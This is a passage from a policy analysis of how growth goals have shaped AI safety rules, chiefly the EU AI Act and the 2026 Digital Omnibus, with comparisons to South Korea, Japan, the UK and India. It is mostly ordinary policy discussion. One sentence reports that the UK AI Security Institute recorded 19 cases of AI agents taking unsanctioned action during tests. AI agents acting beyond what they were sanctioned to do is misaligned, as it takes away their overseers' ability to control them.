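- High-risk systems. These are AI systems in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit, education and policing, and AI that serves as a safety part of products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. Providers must manage the risks, use suitable data, keep logs, document the system and make sure that people can oversee it.
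- Chatbots and synthetic media. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with AI and put a machine-readable mark on AI-generated text, images, audio and video.
- General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Since August 2025 developers have had to document them, inform the companies that build on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data.

Developers of the most powerful models have further duties. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. A developer can try to show that its model is safe enough despite exceeding the EU threshold, and the Commission can add models below it.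 Fines reach 7% of worldwide revenue for a banned use and 3% for most other violations.

The high-risk rules depend on work that other bodies have to finish. For example, a provider of hiring software must use representative data, but the Act doesn't specify how to test whether data is representative. European standards bodies write the tests, and the law presumes that a company following their standards complies. Each member state must also name an authority to approve the independent bodies that inspect some of the products.

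From the start, the Act was partly meant to promote growth, because the Commission thought people would adopt AI only if they trusted it. The Commission published the proposal alongside a plan to make the EU a "world-class hub for AI". Von Thun's chapter *To Innovate or to Regulate?*, in a collection on AI industrial policy, says that some policymakers later used growth as an argument against the Act, particularly after ChatGPT appeared.

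### The fight over foundation models in 2023

The Commission's first draft regulated AI by its use and had no separate rules for the underlying general-purpose models. In May 2022 France, which was chairing the Council, proposed regulating these models regardless of how people used them, according to TIME's *E.U.’s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members*. In June 2023 Parliament voted for duties on all foundation models, as general-purpose models were usually called at the time.

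By then France had a foundation-model company to protect, Mistral, which was founded in April 2023. Cédric O, President Macron's former digital minister, was one of its owners and advisers. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, quotes O saying in 2022 that "we need more regulation", even if that meant different rules in the EU and the US. In October 2023 he warned that the Act could "kill" Mistral. His shares reportedly earned €23 million, which could explain why he changed his mind. But the French government also changed its position, in the same year that Macron announced €500 million for AI "champions".

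Germany's champion, Aleph Alpha, had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, and public authorities were already using its software. Robert Habeck, the economy minister, joined the press conference where it announced $500 million in funding. "If Europe has the best regulation but no European companies, we haven't won much," he said.

Negotiators had been moving towards two tiers of rules, with strict duties only for the most capable models. Parliament and Spain, which then chaired the Council, had proposed a version that included adversarial testing before release and outside audits afterwards (Verfassungsblog, 2023). On 10 November France and Germany rejected binding rules for the models, and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to one of them, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals,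 that he would have put the chance of a deal that day at 10% at most.

France, Germany and Italy then circulated a joint paper calling for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no penalties at first. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, said that if Europe wanted to play in the "top AI league", it should regulate only applications (Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), a Reuters report).

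The three governments mainly argued that danger comes from how people use a model, not from the model itself. This is partly true, since a model that can write malware does no damage until someone uses it that way. But a hospital or bank that builds on a model usually can't inspect or retrain it. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker (2023) objected that correcting the same error in a thousand applications costs more than correcting it once in the model. He also cited a study that estimated compliance costs at about 1% of development costs, even for models smaller than GPT-4. In a mathematical model by Laufer and colleagues, a rule that binds only the companies adapting an AI model can lead the original developer to spend less on safety.

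| | Parliament, June 2023 | Three governments, November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding | Codes of conduct | Binding |
| Coverage | All foundation models | All foundation models | Basic duties for all general-purpose models, heavier ones above 10²⁵ operations |
| Main duties | Risk checks, including for fundamental rights | Publish information on abilities, limits and tests | Documentation; above the threshold also testing, risk reduction and incident reports |
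| Penalties | Fines | None at first | Fines, from August 2026 |

The final Act is softer than Parliament's text but much stricter than the three governments' joint paper. It is also stricter than the Commission's first draft, which had no duties for general-purpose AI models. The governments won fewer duties for ordinary models but didn't get voluntary rules for the most powerful ones.

This is one of the clearest cases of a growth goal softening a safety rule. A stricter draft existed, and economy ministers wanted it changed for the sake of European innovation, by their own account. American companies were also lobbying throughout. In 2023, 78% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI were with corporate interests, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, which still thinks Mistral and Aleph Alpha were decisive. France's reversal supports that view, because American lobbying was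 already under way before it. The coming European elections also put Parliament under pressure to settle.

The joint paper would also have benefited an American company, because it would have exempted OpenAI's GPT-4 from the stricter rules (Fortune, 2023). In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million in it. Some members of Parliament then asked whether Mistral had lobbied on Microsoft's behalf, but nobody has shown that it did.

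The threshold suited the European companies at first. In March 2024 Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that only GPT-4 exceeded it, and Mistral's chief executive called the final Act "perfectly manageable". But a company that used 10²⁴ operations for its largest training run in early 2024 would pass the threshold about 20 months later if its largest runs grew fourfold a year. A European company that catches up would therefore lose its exemption, unless the Commission uses its power to raise the threshold.

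### The Draghi report and the liability directive

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, published *The Future of European Competitiveness*, a report commissioned by the EU. Draghi argued that Europe was falling behind in advanced technology, partly because of heavy regulation, and needed far more investment. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, notes that he wanted lawmakers to simplify EU law and pay special attention to small and medium-sized companies.

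In November 2024 heads of government called for a "simplification revolution", and by June 2026 the Commission had proposed ten packages of changes to existing laws, which also covered farming, chemicals and defence, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council statement. The Commission wanted to cut administrative burdens by at least 25% for all companies, and 35% for small ones, by 2029 (Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*). Like the adoption targets in China's AI Plus plan, these were numerical targets for growth, with no equivalent for safety.

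The AI Liability Directive was one of the first proposals dropped under the competitiveness agenda. The Commission proposed it in 2022 to help people sue over harm caused by AI. Suppose a company's software rejects a qualified applicant because of her ethnicity. To win damages, she must show that the company was at fault and that its fault caused the rejection, although she can't see how the software works. Under the directive, a court could have ordered the company to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presumed the causal link.

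In February 2025 the Commission announced in its annual work programme that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it foresaw no agreement on it. Governments had made little progress on the directive, so it might have failed anyway. But the programme's main theme was a simpler and more competitive Europe, and the announcement came in the same week that US Vice President JD Vance criticized European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. Axel Voss, who led Parliament's work on the directive, wanted to keep it.

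The withdrawal removed no existing duty because the directive had never become law. The EU had adopted a new product liability law in 2024 that covers software and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination, so it would not help the job applicant. The withdrawal therefore left the largest liability gap for harms that the high-risk rules address.

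In April 2025 the Commission published its AI Continent Action Plan, which promised up to five "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI models. The plan also promised a help desk and guidance to make the AI Act easier to follow, but the Commission wasn't yet proposing to change the Act.

### The dispute over the code of practice

The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, and a code of practice sets out how. Independent experts wrote the code for the Commission, with comments from about a thousand companies, researchers and campaign groups. Companies don't have to sign, but those that do can use the code to show that they comply with the Act.

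The code came out in July 2025, two months late. Large American developers complained that the drafts went further than the Act, and the US government also objected. Campaign groups complained that the third draft took discrimination off the list of risks that every signatory had to assess. The final code requires signatories to assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
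- loss of control;
- cyberattack;
- harmful manipulation.

The changes were partly a shift in focus from discrimination to catastrophic risk, and US policy shifted the same way in 2025. The EU still has the most detailed requirements on catastrophic risk of the three jurisdictions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code of practice, while xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act, but it has to find its own way to demonstrate compliance.

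The code is also a reason to doubt that the competitiveness agenda weakened all of Europe's AI rules. Mistral opposed any regulation of foundation models in 2023, but less than two years later it signed the code and accepted detailed safety commitments. Mistral sells to European banks and governments, and being able to show them a signed code may have mattered more to it than freedom from the rules.

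### Why the Commission proposed a delay

In July 2025 more than 40 European chief executives, including Mistral's, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. A Commission spokesperson refused. In September Draghi also called for a pause to the high-risk rules until officials better understood their drawbacks. On 19 November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which delayed those rules and changed several others.

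In its proposal, the European Commission blamed late standards, a lack of guidance, and member states that had not named their authorities or testing bodies. The standards bodies had missed a 2025 deadline. According to the TIC Council, an association of testing companies, many countries had also missed the August 2025 deadline for naming authorities. Its director general told Euronews (2025) that the system could not fully function without those authorities. The association's members earn money from inspections, so they had no incentive to exaggerate the obstacles.

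The Commission also wanted the AI Act changes to save companies money, and it estimated the savings at €297 million to €433 million. Niestadt puts them at up to €429.5 million a year. The €5 billion in savings promised by 2029 would come from the Commission's whole digital package, which includes the AI Act changes (European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025)).

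According to Niestadt's breakdown, the Commission expected savings of €222.75 million from dropping companies' duty to teach their staff about AI, and between €68 million and €204 million from later start dates for the high-risk rules. More than half of the maximum saving would therefore come from a permanent change unrelated to late standards.

### What the Omnibus changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is the final version of the Omnibus. White & Case explains that lawmakers separated it from the rest of the digital package and hurried it through so that the new dates would apply before the old ones arrived. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to start.

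| Rule | Old date | Commission's proposal | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original bans, such as social scoring | February 2025 | Same | Same |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Same | Same |
| Marking of AI-generated content, new systems | 2 August 2026 | Same | Same |
| Marking, systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems in sensitive areas | 2 August 2026 | Six months after support tools are ready, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
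| High-risk systems in products | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after support tools are ready, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| National sandboxes for testing AI | 2 August 2026 | Same | 2 August 2027 |
| Ban on sexual images without consent | None | None | 2 December 2026 |

The high-risk delays are 16 months for sensitive areas and 12 months for products. They have a lasting effect because the Act mostly exempts systems already on the market when the rules begin. If companies launch 300 hiring tools a year in the EU, the 16 extra months add 400 tools that can stay on sale without meeting the high-risk rules. A tool loses the exemption only when its provider changes its design significantly. Software changes often, so many tools would lose the exemption within a few years, but providers also have a reason to launch before December 2027 and change little afterwards. Systems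 for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

The Omnibus therefore both delays the high-risk rules and softens them for some systems. It also directly changes what the Act requires.

| Subject | AI Act of 2024 | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff's understanding of AI | Companies ensure a sufficient level, as far as they can | Governments encourage it | Companies support it, with no required level |
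| Systems in sensitive areas that the provider considers low-risk | Register in an EU database | No registration | Register with fewer details |
| Sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, used to detect bias | Providers of high-risk systems, if strictly necessary | All AI providers and users, if necessary | All AI providers and users, if strictly necessary |
| Companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized | Full requirements | Simpler documents, lower maximum fines | Same as the proposal |
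| AI in machinery | Act applies directly | Same | Machinery law applies, with equivalent duties due by August 2028 |
| Definition of a product's safety part | Broad | Same | Leaves out parts that only add comfort or efficiency, unless their failure is dangerous |
| Overlap with other product laws | Both apply | Same | Commission can switch off duties that a product law already covers |
| Codes of practice | Commission can extend them to the whole EU | Power removed | Power removed |
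| AI that a developer builds on its own model, or AI in the largest platforms | Mostly national authorities | Commission's AI Office | AI Office, with exceptions such as policing |

The change to codes of practice has attracted little attention but affects the most powerful models. Under the original Act, the Commission could have given the code for these models general validity, perhaps extending it to companies like Meta that had refused to sign. The EU says it removed this power because codes have limited legal effect, so they don't need a formal act to approve them. The duties in the Act haven't changed, but the Commission now has one less way to make a reluctant developer follow the code's more detailed version of them.

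### What became stricter

Parliament and the Council added a ban on "nudification" apps to the Commission's proposal after a scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot (Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*). The ban applies from 2 December 2026 and covers AI systems that create realistic sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

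A company may not offer a system designed for this purpose, or a general image generator that lacks adequate safeguards and lets users easily and repeatedly produce such images. An image generator that undresses a photographed person on request, with no filter, would be illegal even if its developer never advertised that use. Developers may still build models that can produce nude images, as long as they prevent abuse. People who use any system for the banned purpose also break the law.

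As with the American checks of 2026, lawmakers acted on a harm that had just become public. The ban probably costs Europe's AI industry little, because few European companies depend on such images. It is good evidence that the EU can tighten rules during a competitiveness drive, but weaker evidence that it would do so if the rules hurt companies it hopes to promote.

Enforcement also became stronger for some companies. The AI Office can now enter the premises of developers whose AI systems it supervises, copy their records, question staff and order access to the systems. It can fine a company up to 5% of its average daily revenue for each day it fails to cooperate. Having a single EU regulator also makes it harder for a large developer to exploit differences between national authorities. The Commission estimated that the new tasks would take 53 full-time staff, 15 of them moved from other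 work, so these powers will have little effect if the budget doesn't cover the other 38.

### Deregulation or orderly phasing?

The Commission presented the new dates as a way to have standards in place before the rules start (European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026)). Critics saw Europe "caving in to Big Tech", in the words of Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026). Parliament's two lead negotiators also described the text differently in the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*. Arba Kokalari spoke of "pressing the pause button" so that Europe could become an AI continent, while Michael McNamara spoke of legal certainty and "preserving the AI Act's architecture".

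The amendments help to test these readings. Parliament and the Council restored several protections that the Commission had wanted to remove:

- Companies must still register systems they consider low-risk, which lets outsiders check for providers that avoid the high-risk rules by misjudging their own products.
- Companies, not only governments, must still do something about their staff's knowledge of AI.
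- Companies may use sensitive data to find bias only if it is strictly necessary.
- Providers of existing systems got four months to start marking AI-generated content, not six.

These changes favour the phasing reading, since lawmakers kept most of the substance and moved the dates. But they also show that the Commission had proposed more than phasing, because missing standards did not justify its proposal to drop a registration duty.

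The change to fixed dates is harder to interpret. The fixed dates are the latest ones the Commission had proposed, so the wait can only be the same or longer. For example, if the Commission had confirmed in January 2027 that standards were ready, the rules on hiring and credit would have applied from July 2027 under its proposal, but under the final law they apply from December 2027. The fixed dates match what CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, had asked for. Lawmakers also had a legitimate reason to choose them, because companies and authorities cannot plan for a date that depends on a future decision.

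The changes for product makers fit the deregulation reading best. The Commission hadn't proposed moving machinery out of the Act's direct reach or narrowing the definition of a safety part. In March 2026, business groups asked lawmakers to regulate AI in regulated products through each sector's own laws, and Parliament's committees moved in that direction the same month. The issue delayed a deal expected in late April, according to Mondaq. The EU justified the machinery change partly by saying that AI can foster innovation in machines.

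The Commission must write equivalent AI safety duties into the machinery law by August 2028, when the high-risk rules for other products start to apply. Factory workers will lose little protection if it does this well and on time, but if it is late, AI in machinery will lack duties equivalent to those for AI in lifts and toys.

The Commission didn't publish an impact assessment, saying that the amendments were technical and that there were no real alternatives to compare. Niestadt notes that not everyone accepted this. A shorter delay and a delay with no other changes were both obvious alternatives. In the consultation, small companies mostly asked for guidance, support tools and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law, which suggests that the Commission could have helped them without reducing their duties.

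Late standards were a real problem, and even some supporters of regulation thought a delay was reasonable. But governments had helped create the need for one. Member states hadn't set up their national authorities on time, then voted to postpone the rules partly for that reason. The Act also lets the Commission write its own technical specifications when standards are late. The Commission may not have had the time and expertise to do this, but it could have started when the standards bodies first fell behind.

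The EU relaxed the high-risk rules but kept the rules for general-purpose models, which France and Germany had fought hardest in 2023. Lawmakers left the model duties and the 10²⁵ threshold unchanged, and the Commission's power to fine developers began on schedule in August 2026. One possible reason is that the code of practice was ready and the high-risk standards weren't. Another is that the EU wanted to help its own industry, since the high-risk rules affect thousands of European manufacturers, banks and software companies, whereas the heaviest model duties fall mostly on a few American developers. Both explanations fit what the EU did, so its choice doesn't show which is right.

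The final vote suggests that some members of Parliament were uneasy. In March, Parliament had adopted its negotiating position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions (European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*). In June, the vote on the agreed text was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions.

The competitiveness agenda for digital law continues beyond the Omnibus. Lawmakers are still negotiating changes to data protection and cybersecurity rules from the same package, and the Commission is reviewing the combined burden of all its digital laws. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to treat the Omnibus as a broad pause. If standards and authorities are ready in 2027 and lawmakers postpone the high-risk rules again, late preparation will not explain the new delay, and it will be a less convincing explanation for the first.

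## Do other countries show the same pattern?

China and the United States host the leading AI developers, and the EU has the broadest AI law, so these three cases are unusual. Most governments regulate models that foreign companies built. South Korea, Japan, the UK and India mostly do so, and all four want AI to raise growth, yet they have chosen very different rules.

| | Growth goal | Main rule | Duties on developers of general-purpose models |
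|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | More than 260,000 GPUs through a plan shared with industry | AI Basic Act, 2026 | Binding, with no fines before January 2027 |
| Japan | Higher productivity under demographic pressure | AI Promotion Act, 2025 | Guidance, no fines |
| UK | Wider adoption, under an action plan of 50 recommendations | Existing regulators apply five shared principles | None in law |
| India | Public computing, data and skills through the IndiaAI Mission | AI Governance Guidelines, 2025 | Voluntary |

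### South Korea

South Korea has the strictest law of the four and a very active industrial policy. Its AI Basic Act has separate categories for "high-impact" systems, which work in sensitive areas, and "high-performance" models, which combine more than 10²⁶ training operations, state-of-the-art ability and potential for severe harm. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore face the EU's heavier duties but not South Korea's.

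*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* finds that Korea is the only country in its sample to have written its own binding duties for developers of general-purpose models. France and Germany get theirs from the EU. But the Korean Act doesn't single out biological weapons or loss of control, and it creates no channel for reporting serious incidents. The only reporting duty is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies, though officials were consulting on a further notice for high-performance models in the summer of 2026.

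Parliament has kept adding support for the industry. Since July 2026, public bodies have had to consider AI products first when they buy, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). In November, the government set out plans to exempt data centres of up to 50 megawatts outside the capital region from an assessment of their effect on the power grid, as 박 (2026) reported in *비수도권 50MW 이하 AIDC 전력평가 면제...지원 기준 구체화*.

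Companies have had to comply with the Act since January 2026, but the government promised not to fine them in the first year. That promise changes only one of the five parts of strictness, enforcement. In early December the Korea Enterprises Federation, which represents employers, asked for a longer grace period because the detailed criteria weren't settled (김 (2026), in *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다”*). The rules have caused real confusion. By late September the ministry's help desk had received 461 online queries, 212 of them about the duty to disclose AI-generated content, even though officials had already published guidelines (조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). As with the EU's late standards, a practical obstacle and business pressure both push towards delay.

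Another business federation has asked for 19 changes to the Act. 박 (2026) reported in *사내용 AI까지 규제?* that the federation complains that AI used only inside a company faces the same rules as AI sold to customers. Chinese companies won an exemption for in-house use in 2023.

Members of South Korea's parliament have proposed both stricter and weaker AI rules. Between 22 June and 3 August they introduced nine bills to amend the AI Basic Act, which 안 (2026) surveyed in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One would let the state designate and supervise models that threaten national security or public safety. Another would make companies set in advance what their AI agents may do. A third would drop the labelling duty for simple edits such as colour correction, expressly to reduce costs and promote the industry. In November the national AI strategy committee decided to revise the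 Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones (김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*), so these amendments will determine whether South Korea's rules become stricter or weaker.

### Japan

Japan's AI Promotion Act came fully into force in September 2025. It gives the government a basis for national planning and research support, and it sets no fines. On paper, Japan's rules are much laxer than South Korea's.

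In practice the gap is probably smaller. A Japanese expert told the mapping's researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". The expert cited the security screening of telecommunications suppliers, where everyone understood the target of the ministry's guidance without being told. Japan also sets requirements as a customer. Under a 2026 guideline on buying generative AI, suppliers must pass tests before a system goes into use and again after a major model update. The guideline covers only companies that sell to the state.

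Japan chose a light law, but calling it a weakened one would require evidence that the government had considered fines or binding duties and dropped them for the sake of growth.

### The United Kingdom

The UK is a better case, because Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models. In January 2025 the new government accepted all 50 recommendations of the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which is mostly about computing power, data, skills and adoption. It has since postponed the promised bill.

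In February 2025 ministers also renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and focused its public role on serious security risks. The institute still works on catastrophic risk, including by testing how much a model adds to what a malicious user could already do. In July 2026 it disclosed 19 cases in which AI agents had taken unsanctioned action during its tests. It has no legal power to demand a model or stop a release.

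The timing fits the growth explanation, but President Trump had taken office three weeks before the renaming. The UK also joined the United States in refusing to sign that month's Paris summit declaration. A wish to stay close to Washington would explain both choices about as well as the Action Plan does.

By October 2026 UK ministers were again talking about new AI laws. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), AI minister Kanishka Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The government was considering using its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to improve the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported that it then proposed a clause that would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world, and criticised the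 idea. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government that couldn't agree on how far rules should go.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued for stricter rules on economic grounds. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) says that AI will not spread through the economy if people don't trust it. It lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any legal right of access to models, any requirement to report incidents and any power to stop a dangerous system.

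Business secretary Jonathan Reynolds took the other side in December, telling the BBC that a national AI law could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Here a minister is invoking the threat of withdrawal from Lancieri and colleagues' "local game". But American developers have stayed in the EU under much heavier duties, although they delayed or skipped some launches there.

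### India

India's growth programme supports start-ups, home-grown models and public computing. In November 2025 the government published guidelines that propose a light approach, an AI safety institute and a national database of AI incidents. Reports to the database would carry no threat of a penalty, to encourage companies to submit them.

India has still imposed binding duties on some companies. In February 2026 it shortened online platforms' deadlines for removing content and added a duty to report some offences. A platform that fails to act loses its protection from liability for what users post. Like China, India imposes binding rules on companies that spread harmful content but only gives advice to developers of general-purpose models.

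### What a mapping of 20 jurisdictions found

Four cases can't show how common this is. The mapping, published in August 2026, covers 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer (19 countries and territories, plus the EU). Between 8 June and 30 July, five researchers searched official texts for rules on assessing systemic risk, testing models, banning dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They found 101 relevant instruments containing 382 provisions, and recorded 205 cases in which a full search found nothing.

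Only 85 of the 382 provisions (22%) are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these, Brazil 18, the UK 12 and South Korea 8, while ten jurisdictions have none. The UK's 12 are all in laws on online safety and crime, and none binds a developer of a general-purpose model. Two of the 136 provisions on testing, one in the EU and one in South Korea, impose a binding duty on the company that built the model. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds.

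These figures cover what governments wrote and don't measure what companies did. The study leaves out defence, national security and voluntary commitments by companies, which in several countries cover the most serious risks. AI tools helped extract most of the records, and the team worked from translations of the Korean texts. But a researcher checked every record, and outside experts reviewed the findings for each country.

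The lack of binding duties on developers is consistent with the idea that growth goals weaken rules. A Canadian expert told the researchers that Canada prefers sector-by-sector rules because it prioritizes commercialization. But another explanation is that none of these governments has a frontier developer on its territory, so they mostly regulate the banks, platforms and public bodies they already supervise.

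### Do countries with smaller AI industries write stricter bills?

The most demanding proposals outside the EU come from Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile. Each has drafted a general AI bill with mandatory duties, while several countries with larger AI industries have taken a voluntary approach. Stricter rules seem to go with smaller AI industries. A government with no AI companies to protect would lose little by regulating foreign ones.

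The mapping study says it raises this question but can't answer it. It covers 20 jurisdictions chosen for variety, not at random, and warns against generalizing from them. Its data also come from a single point in time.

The numbers are also small. Three of the four countries are in the lower half of the study's ranking of national weight. If four of the 20 ranked jurisdictions were picked at random, at least three would be in the lower half about 29% of the time. The ranking combines six equally weighted scores, including defence, diplomacy and a country's part in international AI governance, so it doesn't measure the AI industry, and a country can rise in it by being active in regulation.

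None of the four bills has passed, so comparing them with enacted laws is misleading. The EU's foundation-model rules, China's chatbot rules and New York's RAISE Act all became weaker between an early draft and the final text. Opponents have hardly changed Kenya's bill, whereas Japan's law has been through the whole legislative process. Brazil's bill has been in committee for more than three years. In Chile, academics, companies and civil society groups all opposed the bill at public hearings, and the government that took office in March 2026 hasn't backed it.

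South Korea also does not fit a simple inverse relation. It ranks fourth in the study and has large chip and internet companies, yet it passed a law with binding duties for developers.

### What a proper test would need

Testing for the pattern in other countries requires a measure of strictness that goes beyond the text of the law. The Korean Act contained enforceable duties throughout 2026, although the government was not issuing fines. Japanese guidance is not compulsory, but companies may feel considerable pressure to follow it. The measure also needs separate scores for each part of strictness and each kind of risk.

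Prabhakar and colleagues offer the most developed method, with 25 criteria in five categories. Evaluators grade a country's official instruments from 1 to 5 as they stood on a stated date, cite a source for each grade, and work independently before comparing results. When the law changes, they score the new version and keep the old one, as a before-and-after study requires. But the researchers have described their eight jurisdictions without scoring them. Their only worked example is for legal force, on which the EU and South Korea would get 5 and Singapore's voluntary framework would get 2. Averaging the grades can also mislead because they are ranks, and the step from no provision to a vague one may matter less than the step from a partial rule to a clear one.

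Industrial ambition is hard to compare across countries because the available figures count different things. South Korea's 260,000 GPUs are a plan that includes private companies, while India's 38,000 are public and already available. The EU's €200 billion target for AI investment mixes public and private money, whereas Singapore's S$1 billion over five years is a government commitment. Annual public spending on AI as a share of GDP would be a fairer measure. Researchers would also have to leave lighter regulation out of the measure of industrial ambition, since it would otherwise count there and in the measure of how strict safety rules are.

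Dates matter most, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose researchers score duties on developers from 0 to 10. Country A launches a large AI plan in 2025, and its score falls from 6 to 4 by 2027. Country B launches no plan, but its score falls from 6 to 5 over the same period, perhaps because the United States dropped its own rules. The plan then explains at most one of the two points that country A lost, assuming the two scores would have moved together without it. Scores from several earlier years could help to check that assumption.

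Few real countries fit this design. India published its AI strategy in 2018, long before anyone wrote rules for general-purpose models, so researchers can't measure how strict its rules were before the strategy. South Korea put promotion and regulation in the same statute. The UK comes closest, with a promise in 2024 and a growth plan in 2025, but the US government changed at the same time. It is also hard to find a country without any AI plan to serve as country B, so researchers would have to compare large plans with small ones.

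With 20 countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 (1 is a perfect match) before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The EU, France and Germany share one AI law, and counting them as one case leaves 18 cases and raises the threshold to 0.47. A real but modest effect of growth goals would therefore go undetected.

The mapping study suggests repeating the work after 12 months. That would give the first before-and-after data on most of these countries and show whether the four bills had passed and in what form. By then South Korea will also have decided whether to start issuing fines.

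## Do strict safety rules cost growth or technological leadership?

A government that softens a safety rule for the sake of growth assumes that the strict version would hold its industry back. In the two-state game, this is an assumption about the size of *a*, the advantage a lax state gains over a strict one. If *a* is small, the government gives up safety for little gain. The evidence suggests that strict rules cost the largest AI developers little but can cost small companies a lot, and that some duties are far more expensive than others.

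### The Regulation Sacrifice

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the case for softer rules the Regulation Sacrifice. Its supporters believe that each extra month of speed does more for national security than safety oversight could, and Abiri sums up their plan as "win first, tidy up later". He finds the belief among American officials and AI companies and, in a narrower form, in Beijing. It rests on three premises:

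- A country that removes its rules can gain a lasting lead over its rivals.
- Rules cost enough time or money to matter in the race.
- Getting ahead adds more security than loosely governed AI takes away.

Abiri argues that all three are false. He accepts that they are linked, since even a one-year lead might justify the sacrifice if a country could use it to secure its critical infrastructure. The lead is worth much less if rivals acquire the same abilities a year later.

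### How long is the American lead?

Abiri's main evidence against a lasting lead comes from Stanford University's 2025 AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 and by 1.7% in February 2025. The gap shrank even though the United States had about ten times China's AI computing power and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes this to how quickly AI knowledge spreads. Developers release open models, researchers change jobs, and the price of running a model of a given ability fell 280-fold in two years.

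The gap on that website has not closed any further. In March 2026 it was 2.7%, with Anthropic's leading model at 1,503 points and ByteDance's at 1,464 (The Next Web, 2026). Arena scores work like chess ratings, so a 39-point lead means that people preferred the American model about 56% of the time. The percentage gap means little because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every score would reduce it to 1.6% without changing any votes.

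Other measures give very different results. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the gap was about 3% in October, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. Stanford's 2.7% dates from roughly the same months as Bloomberg's 15%, so the two must measure different things. In late October the testing firm Artificial Analysis added harder software and science tasks and more unpublished questions to its index. By early December the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, as the entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026) noted in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*. The same Kimi model ranked fourth in the world on the old index and twelfth on the new one.

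For policy, it is more useful to ask how many months China is behind. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the American frontier. On CAISI's scale, if V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance. CAISI has a stake in the result because one of its jobs is to track American competitiveness, but it chose its tests before seeing the scores. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, DeepSeek itself conceded a lag of three to six months. Epoch AI puts China's average lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of 4 to 14.

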